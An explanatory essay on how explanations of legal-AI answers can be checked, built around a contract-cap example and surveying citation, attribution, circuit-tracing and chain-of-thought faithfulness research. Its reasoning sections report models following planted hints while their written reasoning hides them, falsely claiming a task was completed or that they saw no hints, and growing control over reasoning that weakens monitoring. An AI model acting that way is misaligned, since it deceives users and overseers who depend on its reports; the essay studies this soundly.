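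*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of whether models can find flaws in contracts, classes conflicting obligations in different sections as an "inconsistency". It also counts conflicts between a contract and the law. Clause 14.2 and Schedule 3 conflict, but the contract states which one prevails, so the customer has no drafting error to notice.

Some errors become easier to see if the tool must cite a passage for every answer. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested models on how ten contracts would treat a claim in each of 58 scenarios. The models often classified a claim as denied when the contract had no clause on the subject. A reviewer who asked to see the clause behind the denial would find none.

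Newer models have made hallucinations, the most visible errors, rare in some products. Astra for Law 6.2 averages about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks. But other models released in the same months average between 0.6 and 1.7 per task, so a buyer cannot assume that a new model rarely hallucinates. Astra for Law still fails 5.6% of the criteria, and since it rarely hallucinates, most of those failures must be omissions or poor analysis.

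Completeness has also improved, though it is uncertain by how much. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model passed only 7.1% of the tasks in May 2026. By November, the best pass rate in Vals AI's test was 27.1%. Part of that increase may have come from changes to the benchmark, because Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet, each of which had made its task impossible to pass.

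There is less evidence about interactions between clauses. ContractEval tests one category of clause at a time, so a model can do well without comparing two clauses. Harvey's tasks require agents to combine documents, but the published scores do not separate missed interactions from other failures. A supplier could provide this evidence by putting overriding schedules in a few hundred test contracts and publishing how many its tool finds.

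## What kinds of explanation can be given for a language model's answer?

When a contract tool reports that liability for data breaches is uncapped, a lawyer can get several kinds of explanation. The tool can quote the contract or state its reasons. The lawyer or the supplier can also edit the contract to see whether the answer changes, score how much each passage contributed, or trace the computation inside the model. Quotations and stated reasons come with the answer and take almost no extra computation. The other methods need extra runs of the model or access to its internals, but they can reveal things that the model's text leaves out.

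### Quotations and citations

An ordinary program can check a quotation by searching the source for the same characters. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) used this check on AI tools that draft education plans. In a test on ten interviews, 95.0% of the parent quotes from DeepSeek-V3.2 appeared word for word in the transcript, compared with 46.9% of those from GPT-5.4. The instructions had not asked for exact quotes, and ignoring punctuation raised GPT-5.4's rate to 59.4%. A contract tool can reject any quotation that fails the search, which would remove invented quotations but keep the one from clause 14.2.

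A harder check is whether the passage supports the claim, and the result depends heavily on how strict the standard is. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined medical claims that models had backed with verbatim quotes. The quotes supported 99.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims by a lenient standard but only 37.8% by a strict one. By the strict standard, they supported 59.3% of its claims of under 25 words and 28.1% of those of 35 words or more, probably because longer claims contain more details that the quote doesn't cover.

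*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that research questions on the web and write reports with citations. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts cited to it in only 39% to 77% of cases. More searching reduced factual support: as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the score fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

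These scores may be too harsh. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have marked some sources as failing to support sentences they were not cited for. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search.

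A firm might ask a second model to check the citations, but models tend to accept a passage because it is on the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed the page numbers in legal citations so that they pointed to the wrong page of the right case. In the basic setting, the models caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of these errors. GPT-4o, which caught the most, also flagged 34.9% of the correct citations.

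Even a perfect checker would approve the citation of clause 14.2, because it would look only at that clause and the cap is in Schedule 3.

### The model's stated reasons

A tool can also give a rationale, such as "Clause 14.2 sets no limit on liability for data breaches, and the playbook requires unlimited liability." The model writes the rationale the same way it writes the answer, by predicting one piece of text after another. The lawyer can check each step against the contract and the playbook, as she would with a colleague's memo, to see whether the rationale justifies the answer. To find out whether the rationale is faithful, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer and the stated reasons change together.

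Asking the model what would have changed its answer doesn't solve this. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite an input so that their own answer would have been different. The rewrites usually changed the answer but altered far more of the input than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models typically made edits too small to change the answer. A contract tool might likewise give the lawyer the false assurance that it would have reported a cap if any schedule had contained one, when Schedule 3 does contain one.

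### Editing the contract

A counterfactual explanation describes how a different input would have changed the output, for example "if clause 14.2 had contained a cap, the answer would have been 'capped'". A lawyer can test the explanation by editing a copy of the contract and running the tool again.

The simplest edit is to delete a passage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) turns this into a score:

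score = Pr(claim, with the passage present) − Pr(claim, with the passage removed)

Suppose the tool answers "uncapped" in 94% of repeated runs, whether or not the contract includes Schedule 3. The schedule's score is then 0. If deleting clause 14.2 lowers the figure to 40%, that clause scores 0.54. The lawyer knows that the tool relied on the clause and not on the schedule. She doesn't know whether the software failed to load the schedule or the model received it but didn't use it, but she could find out from a log of the text that reached the model.

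Deletion can mislead when the same information appears twice. If the order form also mentions the £50,000 cap, a tool that took the figure from Schedule 3 could still report it after the lawyer deletes the schedule. A better test is to change the figure to £70,000 everywhere it appears and ask what the cap is. A tool that reports £70,000 must have taken it from the contract. The lawyer can find out which document the tool used by changing the figure in only one of them.

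Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this method to measure how often models cite a passage but answer from memory. They gave six small open models questions along with retrieved passages, and looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They then replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that repeated the original value had answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% of the claims with the smallest model and 15.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

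The rate depends on how believable the false value is. For the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, it was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. In about a quarter of its records, the model's answer also gave both dates and disputed the source. A lawyer who tries the same test should therefore choose a plausible figure.

Software that checks whether a cited passage supports an answer did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That explains why such checks fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't fit their experiment, where the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory and a better checker should have detected this.

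In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested what makes a model cite one passage rather than another. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of this answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still available. Between 9% and 15% of citations moved this way on questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 2.9% on questions based on other web pages. Three models that had been trained further with rewards for correct answers did about the same or slightly worse.

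A citation that moves shows that the model matched wording, though it may still have used the passage it first cited. Contracts repeat phrases such as "liability under this Agreement" from clause to clause, so matching by wording could easily produce a citation to the wrong clause. Answering from memory may be less of a problem, because a model cannot have memorised a private contract. However, it was trained on many standard contracts and might fill a gap with the usual term. Both experiments used small models that are now about two years old, so the rates for current commercial models could be quite different.

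Counterfactuals also create a problem when someone else chooses them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that many can be true of one decision. A rejected job applicant might have been hired if he had another year of experience, and might also have been hired if he were white. An employer that tells him only about the experience has told the truth but hidden his grounds for a complaint. Similarly, a supplier of contract software could truthfully say that the tool would have reported a cap if clause 14.2 had contained one, and offer this as proof that the tool reads carefully. The paper proposes letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. A lawyer with access to the contract tool can already do this, but a loan applicant usually can't.

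### Scoring each passage

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributes to the output. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes many small variations of the input, records the model's output for each one, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. For a contract, it might delete passages at random a few hundred times. The formula gives each passage a weight, which shows roughly how much its presence raises or lowers the chance that the model answers "uncapped".

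One weight per passage cannot represent an interaction. The order-of-precedence clause matters only if the contract also contains clause 14.2 and Schedule 3, which conflict. SHAP, the other widely used method, handles this by averaging over combinations. It is based on the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

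Here n is the number of passages, S is any group of passages without passage i, and v(S) is the model's output given only that group. The sum covers every such group. The last bracket is the change in output from adding passage i to the group, and the fraction weights each group so that the sum averages this change over every order in which the passages could be added.

Suppose a better tool than the one in our example reads the contract properly, and we vary only three passages.

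| Passages the tool sees | Chance that it answers "uncapped" |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 40% |
| Clause 14.2 | 94% |
| Schedule 3 | 10% |
| Precedence clause | 40% |
| Clause 14.2 and Schedule 3 | 70% |
| Clause 14.2 and precedence clause | 94% |
| Schedule 3 and precedence clause | 10% |
| All three | 10% |

There are six possible orders. Schedule 3 comes first in two of them and lowers the figure by 30 points each time. In one order it follows only clause 14.2 and lowers the figure by 24 points, and in another it follows only the precedence clause and lowers it by 30. It comes last in the remaining two and lowers the figure by 84 points each time. The average is (30 + 30 + 24 + 30 + 84 + 84) / 6 = 47, so its Shapley value is −47 points. The same calculation gives +37 for clause 14.2 and −20 for the precedence clause. The three values add up to −30, which is the change from 40% with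 none of the passages to 10% with all of them.

The faulty tool would answer "uncapped" 94% of the time when it saw clause 14.2 and 40% of the time when it didn't, so clause 14.2 would score +54. The other two passages would score 0. Schedule 3's zero would be a valuable clue for a lawyer who already suspected that the schedule mattered. But a schedule of delivery dates would correctly score 0 too, so she couldn't tell from the score alone which zeros to worry about.

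The exact calculation is also impossible for a whole contract. With 120 clauses there are 2¹²⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁶, so software has to estimate the values from a sample. Abbas and colleagues tested a sampling method called ContextCite, which is similar to LIME and deletes passages at random 64 times for each claim. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.507 at separating claims based on the passages from claims based on memory. They suggest that deletion measures how much a passage adds to the likelihood of a claim, not where the claim came from.

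The numbers are also easy to misread. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A chart of SHAP values for age slopes upwards, so she might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if her patient were older. But in one of their examples the prediction falls, because changing the patient's age also changes the contributions of other features, possibly including chest pain during exercise. The chart reliably shows the effect of age only if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature. The precedence clause also breaks this condition, since it scores −20 here but would score 0 in a contract without Schedule 3.

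### Tracing the model's computation

Language models compute with large sets of numbers that people cannot read directly. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic proposed, tries to show which parts of this computation led to a particular output. According to *WASD* (2026), researchers first build a replacement model by swapping some of the original parts for more readable ones trained to imitate them. The readable parts contain features, which are patterns that ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers then draw a graph from the input through the active features to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses a version that calculates the strength of each link by multiplying the first feature's activity by its influence on the next.

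For example, a model that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas should first identify Texas and then Austin. A good trace would show a group of features for Texas between the question and the answer. People normally sort the features into such groups by hand, which is slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do this instead, and the model found the middle step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals.

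Contracts are much longer than these questions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing the answer to one simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful AI chip. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced a model with two billion parameters, skipped any prompt longer than 550 characters. A 30-page contract might have 80,000 characters, about 145 times that limit. A law firm also cannot trace a commercial model whose internals the developer keeps private.

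Without these obstacles, a trace might show whether the model had recognised the cap in Schedule 3 and at what point the cap stopped affecting the computation, which would help a developer repair the tool. But the trace describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so researchers still have to suppress a feature in the original and see whether the answer changes. *ADAG* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the steps in a trace match a procedure that people would understand. The lawyer can learn most of what she needs to know with much less work by editing Schedule 3 and seeing whether the answer changes.

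### What would prove the answer wrong?

An explanation that seems absurd doesn't necessarily show that the decision was a mistake. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chance of approval, which contradicts her intuition. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that even if her intuition is correct and LIME describes the model accurately, the conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate for some case similar to hers, not that the bank misjudged her.

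A similar result has been proved for counterfactuals. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a bank refuses one applicant but would approve another who is almost identical. If the two should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether it is the refusal or the approval. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a decision almost always stays the same, has the same limitation.

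Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision:

- **Incorrect data.** The applicant shows that the bank recorded her income wrongly and that the model would approve her with the right figure.
- **Overruling evidence.** She provides relevant information that the model never considered, such as a new job.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the bank could just as reasonably have used any of 100 models, and 70 would refuse her while 30 would approve her. If refusal is right, 30 of the models are wrong, and if approval is right, 70 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

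In contract review, the tool may have read an old draft, it may never have received Schedule 3, or several comparable tools may disagree about whether liability is capped. Reviewers should look more closely when tools disagree, but agreement proves less, because tools that all received only the main body of the contract would make the same mistake.

The proofs concern models that score people on a list of features. Freiesleben and colleagues expect them to extend to other methods, such as tracing a model's internals, but have not proved this. The limitation also matters less for contracts, because a lawyer can check the tool's answer by reading Schedule 3, whereas a bank cannot observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. An attribution score of zero can direct the lawyer to the page that proves the tool wrong, though the score itself is not proof.

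### Does the law need explanations or justifications?

If technical explanations cannot show that a decision was wrong, perhaps the law should require a legal justification instead. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that consumers who apply for credit need one that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connects them in an argument that the consumer and a supervisor can examine. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that the repayments would take 45% of her income and that its limit is 35%. This would give her far more to dispute than a list of feature weights.

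Górski's argument relies on how we treat judges. We expect a judgment to give reasons that are legally sound, not to describe the judge's brain activity or mood. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise do more than report the score. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, similarly argues that people who use an AI system should be able to justify the decisions they base on it.

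The weakness of this position is that a justification can be good without being faithful. If the bank's model marked the applicant down for her postcode, a careful paragraph about her income would hide that. Górski accepts that language models can produce "seemingly convincing" justifications that contain false information, and suggests adding a layer of logical rules written by experts. Those rules would help with false statements, but not with true ones that leave out the postcode. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied, so a justification alone would not satisfy EU data protection law.

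Günther and colleagues would keep technical explanations but require the provider to state what each one means on an "explanation card". In one of their examples, which uses an old dataset, a rejected loan applicant receives advice to increase her savings to 100 German marks. The card adds that the advice also holds for any higher amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result. For the doctor, the card adds two lines to the SHAP chart that show how far the prediction could actually change with age. If the lines are far apart, she knows not to rely on the slope.

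They suggest that cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings, and these examples use tables of data instead of documents, but the idea is easy to apply to a quotation. A card for the contract tool could state that the quoted words appear in clause 14.2, that the tool searched only the main body of the contract, and that the quotation therefore doesn't rule out a cap in a schedule. Such a card would probably have helped our lawyer more than anything else in this dispute, and it would cost the supplier very little.

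Freiesleben and colleagues want the law to give people evidence as well as explanations. They argue that the GDPR may already entitle someone to see the data used in a decision about her, try alternative inputs, submit further information, and learn how much equally good models disagree about her case. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and could expose trade secrets, but argue that a right to contest a decision means little without it.

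*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) defends explanations in the form of arguments, because further facts or stronger rules can defeat a legal conclusion. In one approach it describes, a past case becomes one rule that favours the plaintiff, one that favours the defendant, and a priority rule that decides between them. The liability terms fit this structure closely. Clause 14.2 supports "uncapped", Schedule 3 supports "capped at £50,000", and the order-of-precedence clause makes the schedule prevail.

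This format would show the lawyer where to attack the tool's conclusion and let her add a missing rule, but it wouldn't find the rule for her. If the software never retrieved Schedule 3, the tool would present only the argument based on clause 14.2, which would look sound. A tool could reduce this risk by always listing the documents it searched for opposing terms, provided that ordinary software, not the model, produces the list.

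## Does a model's written reasoning show why it gave its answer?

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they answer. Experiments since 2023 show that this reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, though a lawyer might reasonably read it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. The reasoning is a better guide to why the model gave its answer when the model cannot do the task without writing out the steps.

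### The planted-note test

To find out whether reasoning leaves out a cause, researchers plant one. They add a hint to the prompt, keep only the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the written reasoning acknowledges it:

faithfulness rate = (influenced cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced cases)

Suppose a firm tests its tool on ten supply contracts, each with a liability cap that the playbook forbids. Without a hint, the tool correctly rejects nine and accepts one. The firm then adds a note to each prompt that reads "counsel already approved this". The tool now accepts that contract and five more, so the note influenced five cases. In two of them, the reasoning mentions counsel's approval. In the other three, the reasoning gives different grounds, for example that the cap is normal for the industry. The faithfulness rate is 2/5, or 40%.

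The other five contracts don't count, even if the reasoning mentions the note, because the answer stayed the same. The five that do count are far too few for a reliable estimate. With two mentions out of five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Models also sometimes change their answers between identical runs, so a careful tester would repeat the runs without the note before concluding that the note made the difference.

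A lawyer who relies on the reasoning needs to know how often the note changes the answer without the reasoning mentioning it, which the faithfulness rate doesn't measure. Here that happens in three out of ten contracts. A tool with a poor faithfulness rate may rarely mislead her if notes rarely change its answers.

### What the hint tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their prompts included features that favoured a particular answer, such as sample questions whose answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured answer, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the pattern.

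In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested two models that developers had trained to reason at length, unlike models that write out reasoning only when prompted to. It added hints to the questions, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a lawyer can't assume that longer reasoning is more likely to show what influenced the answer.

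Anthropic also rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a medical question lists four things that might increase cancer risk, and a hint points to fish, which is wrong. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. The argument is a rationalisation, because the model reached its answer another way.

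The largest of these tests, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), ran 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, with six kinds of hint that each pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds that used text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used had little to do with its rate.

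The table shows six of the models. The last column multiplies the share of runs in which the model followed the hint by the share of those runs in which its reasoning did not acknowledge the hint. The result is approximate because the first column averages all six kinds of hint and the second covers only five.

| Model | Followed the hint | Acknowledged it when followed | Followed without acknowledging |
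|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | about 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | about 14% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | about 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | about 10% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | about 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | about 5% |

Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the worst faithfulness rate, but Qwen3.5-27B follows hints twice as often, so a user would see the two models follow a hint without acknowledging it about equally often.

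How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They did so 79.4% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model itself had given the same answer before. The last two are closest to what a contract tool will encounter, since a file often contains an email from a senior colleague who thinks the terms are fine, or the tool's own report on an earlier draft. Where the opinion appears may also matter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on how such a cue reaches the model.

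Models may mention accurate hints even less often. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Failing to mention an accurate email does no harm at first, but a lawyer who later reuses the review won't know that it depended on the email.

### How much depends on who is counting?

DeepSeek R1 scored 39% for acknowledging hints in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and his judge may have counted more answers as acknowledging the hint. Buyers should therefore be wary of any single figure for a model.

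The scoring method makes a large difference even on identical text. Young also tried searching the reasoning for words such as "professor" and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges. For the professor hint, this method gave a faithfulness rate of 97.3%, against 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The rates probably differ because the word search accepts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. For example, "Counsel has approved this, but in any case the cap is standard" mentions the note but doesn't present it as a reason for the answer. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness, as these tests define it, is not an objective property of a model.

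Both scoring methods put Seed-1.6-Flash last and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale at or near the top, so they do detect real differences between some models. But their scores differ too much for a company to set a threshold, such as 80%, without also specifying who does the scoring.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which leaves out the hint is not necessarily unfaithful. Suppose the note about counsel's approval makes the model more likely to write about industry practice, and what it writes then leads it to accept the cap. The reasoning is incomplete because it doesn't mention the note, but the steps it does contain produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava want researchers to test directly whether the written steps affect the answer, for example by corrupting them and checking whether the answer changes.

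The distinction between false and incomplete reasoning matters more to researchers than to the lawyer. Either way, she won't find out that the tool accepted the cap because of a note, so she won't know to ask whether counsel really approved it.

### Reasoning that the lawyer never sees

Many products show only the final answer with a short rationale, which hides much of what the written reasoning contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%.

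One of the models Young tested, GPT-OSS-120B, referred to the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. These keyword counts include passing mentions, but the gap is too large for passing mentions to explain. A supplier with access to the reasoning could search it for words such as "approved", "previous review" and "as instructed", and show the lawyer any matches.

The pattern has exceptions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a test with health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers. The model's written reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of the opinion, but its final answers cited the opinion more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's answers did. So a lawyer who can see both the reasoning and the answer should read both.

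### When the reasoning is more informative

Anthropic points out that the multiple-choice questions in these tests are a weakness because the models could answer them without writing out any reasoning. On a harder task, a model might need to write down a piece of information to use it.

Older experiments support this. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning rather than the prompt. They cut the reasoning off partway and asked for the answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the written steps.

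In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The share of the population with at least four is therefore 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. The written steps determined its answer in this case. Across a set of similar algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time. On school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, because the model mostly gave the same answer with or without it.

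Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the words in the reasoning mattered. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come just from extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the models weren't encoding hidden information in the exact phrasing. But the researchers could not observe the models' internal process, so these tests rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness without proving that the reasoning is faithful.

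The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI tested whether a second model could detect various influences and behaviours by reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. The second model did worse than when it read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, mainly because GPT-6 Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed on most tests when the reasoning was longer, but not on the test involving the patient's opinion.

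Two of OpenAI's examples show that how much a model's written reasoning reveals depends on the task. In one, GPT-6 Astra was told not to reason about a trivia question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. In the other, it had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters. It followed the instruction, and its calculation was still readable. The model could recall the trivia answer without written steps, but it seems to have needed them for the physics problem. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

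Models are getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When the reasoning was roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (short chunks of text) long, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

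More capable models also need written steps for fewer tasks. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight tasks, their largest model was less likely to change its answer after written reasoning than a model with about a thirteenth as many parameters. A task that requires written steps today may not require them in two years.

A model's reasoning should be most informative when the model has to work to use the information it is given, which a hard question doesn't always require. A hint that states the answer makes a hard question easy, because the model can copy it. Anthropic's finding that faithfulness was lower on harder questions therefore need not contradict this.

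A current model can probably report that clause 14.2 contains no cap without writing out any reasoning, so any reasoning it does write may have played little part in its answer. Working out that Schedule 3 overrides clause 14.2 requires the model to connect three passages, and a model that does this is more likely to write down the steps, which the lawyer can look for. If the reasoning never mentions a schedule or the order of precedence, she can't tell whether the model considered them, but she has good reason to read them herself.

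### Asking the model about itself

When a model's written reasoning leaves something out, asking the model about it does not produce a dependable answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models said they saw no hints in a question, even though their answers had demonstrably used one. Models also did badly when Mayne and colleagues asked them for the smallest change that would have altered their answer.

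Models do better at judging work that is in front of them. In one test in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models checked each step of their own solutions to difficult problems in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed an illogical shortcut. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so a lawyer who relied on such a check would spend most of her time on false alarms. The paper also looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions without planted hints. The rate of after-the-fact rationalisation ranged from 0.04% for one model to 13% for another, so it is much rarer without such hints.

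This doesn't mean the model was aware of the shortcut when it took it. Checking a finished argument is a different task from reporting what produced it, and a second model could do the checking just as well. A contract tool's criticism of its own report can therefore be a useful review of the argument, but is poor evidence of how the tool produced the argument.

Models' statements about themselves also reflect their training. In interviews with Anthropic, the concern Mythos 5.1 raised most often was whether its self-reports were valid, since it might answer positively only because of its training. That statement is itself a self-report, so it proves little. Mythos 5.1 is also less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. A statement such as "I checked every schedule" should therefore be true more often, but software can check it against a log of the files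 the model opened.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

When a calibrated tool reports 100 findings at 90% confidence each, about 90 of them are correct. If only 70 are, the tool is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict, to some extent, whether they will answer a question correctly. But their answers don't always reflect this ability, as the confident errors in the test on Indian contract law showed. A newer model is not necessarily more cautious. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

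Even perfect calibration wouldn't tell our lawyer which ten of the 100 findings are wrong, because it describes groups of findings. It also depends on what the model received. A tool that has only the main body of the contract may be right 95% of the time about whether that text contains a cap, but that doesn't justify 95% confidence that the whole contract contains no cap. Confidence also doesn't show why the model gave its answer. A model can be 95% sure of an answer because of a note that its reasoning never mentions.

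### An explanation requested months later

Suppose the data breach happens eighteen months after the company signs. The customer discovers the £50,000 cap and asks the tool why it reported that liability was uncapped. The tool replies that it compared clause 14.2 with all the schedules and found no conflicting term.

The model writes this reply as new text. It has no access to the original run unless someone saved a record and includes it in the new prompt. Even then, the model reads the old report much as another reader would and writes a plausible account of it. The question may also influence the reply. If the customer mentions the cap, the model can easily produce an apology for overlooking Schedule 3, whether or not it ever received the schedule.

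The tool may also now run on a different model from the one that reviewed the contract, even if its name is the same. OpenAI notes in its system card that its comparison scores for models already on the market may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

An explanation the model gives later can still help justify its answer, since the lawyer can check the arguments against the contract, but it shouldn't count as evidence of how the model reached that answer. US courts are suspicious of reasons an agency gives after it has acted, and there is even less reason to trust a model's later explanation, because an official, unlike the model, might remember making the decision. A company that must explain the procedure it "actually applied", as the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires, needs records from the time of the decision, because asking the model again cannot establish what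 that procedure was.

### What to save

| Save at the time | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the supplier's instructions, the playbook and any notes | Which rules and hints the model received | Whether a particular note changed the answer |
| The document text that reached the model | Whether Schedule 3 was in it | Whether the model used it |
| The model's name, version and settings | Which system answered | That another run would give the same answer |
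| The output, its time, and any written reasoning | What the tool reported before signature | Why the model reported it |
| The reviewer's edits and approval, with times | What she changed and when she approved | Whether she read the parts she left alone |

In the clause 14.2 dispute, the second row would probably settle the most. If Schedule 3 is missing from the saved text, the software that loaded the files caused the error, and the tool's later statement that it checked the schedule is false. If the schedule is there, the files loaded correctly and the error happened at a later step. The company needs to save the text that the model received as well as the original files, because the folder of PDFs would be complete in both cases.

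Recording which model gave an answer can be hard. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so someone who had saved only the answer would have credited it to the wrong model.

The full written reasoning may not be available, since many commercial models provide only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats protecting exact reasoning as a matter of cyber safety. (Distillation means training one model on another's output.) A customer who can get only the summary should save it, though summarizing can lose details that were in the full reasoning. Losing the full reasoning is less serious than losing the prompt, because the reasoning often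 leaves out hints.

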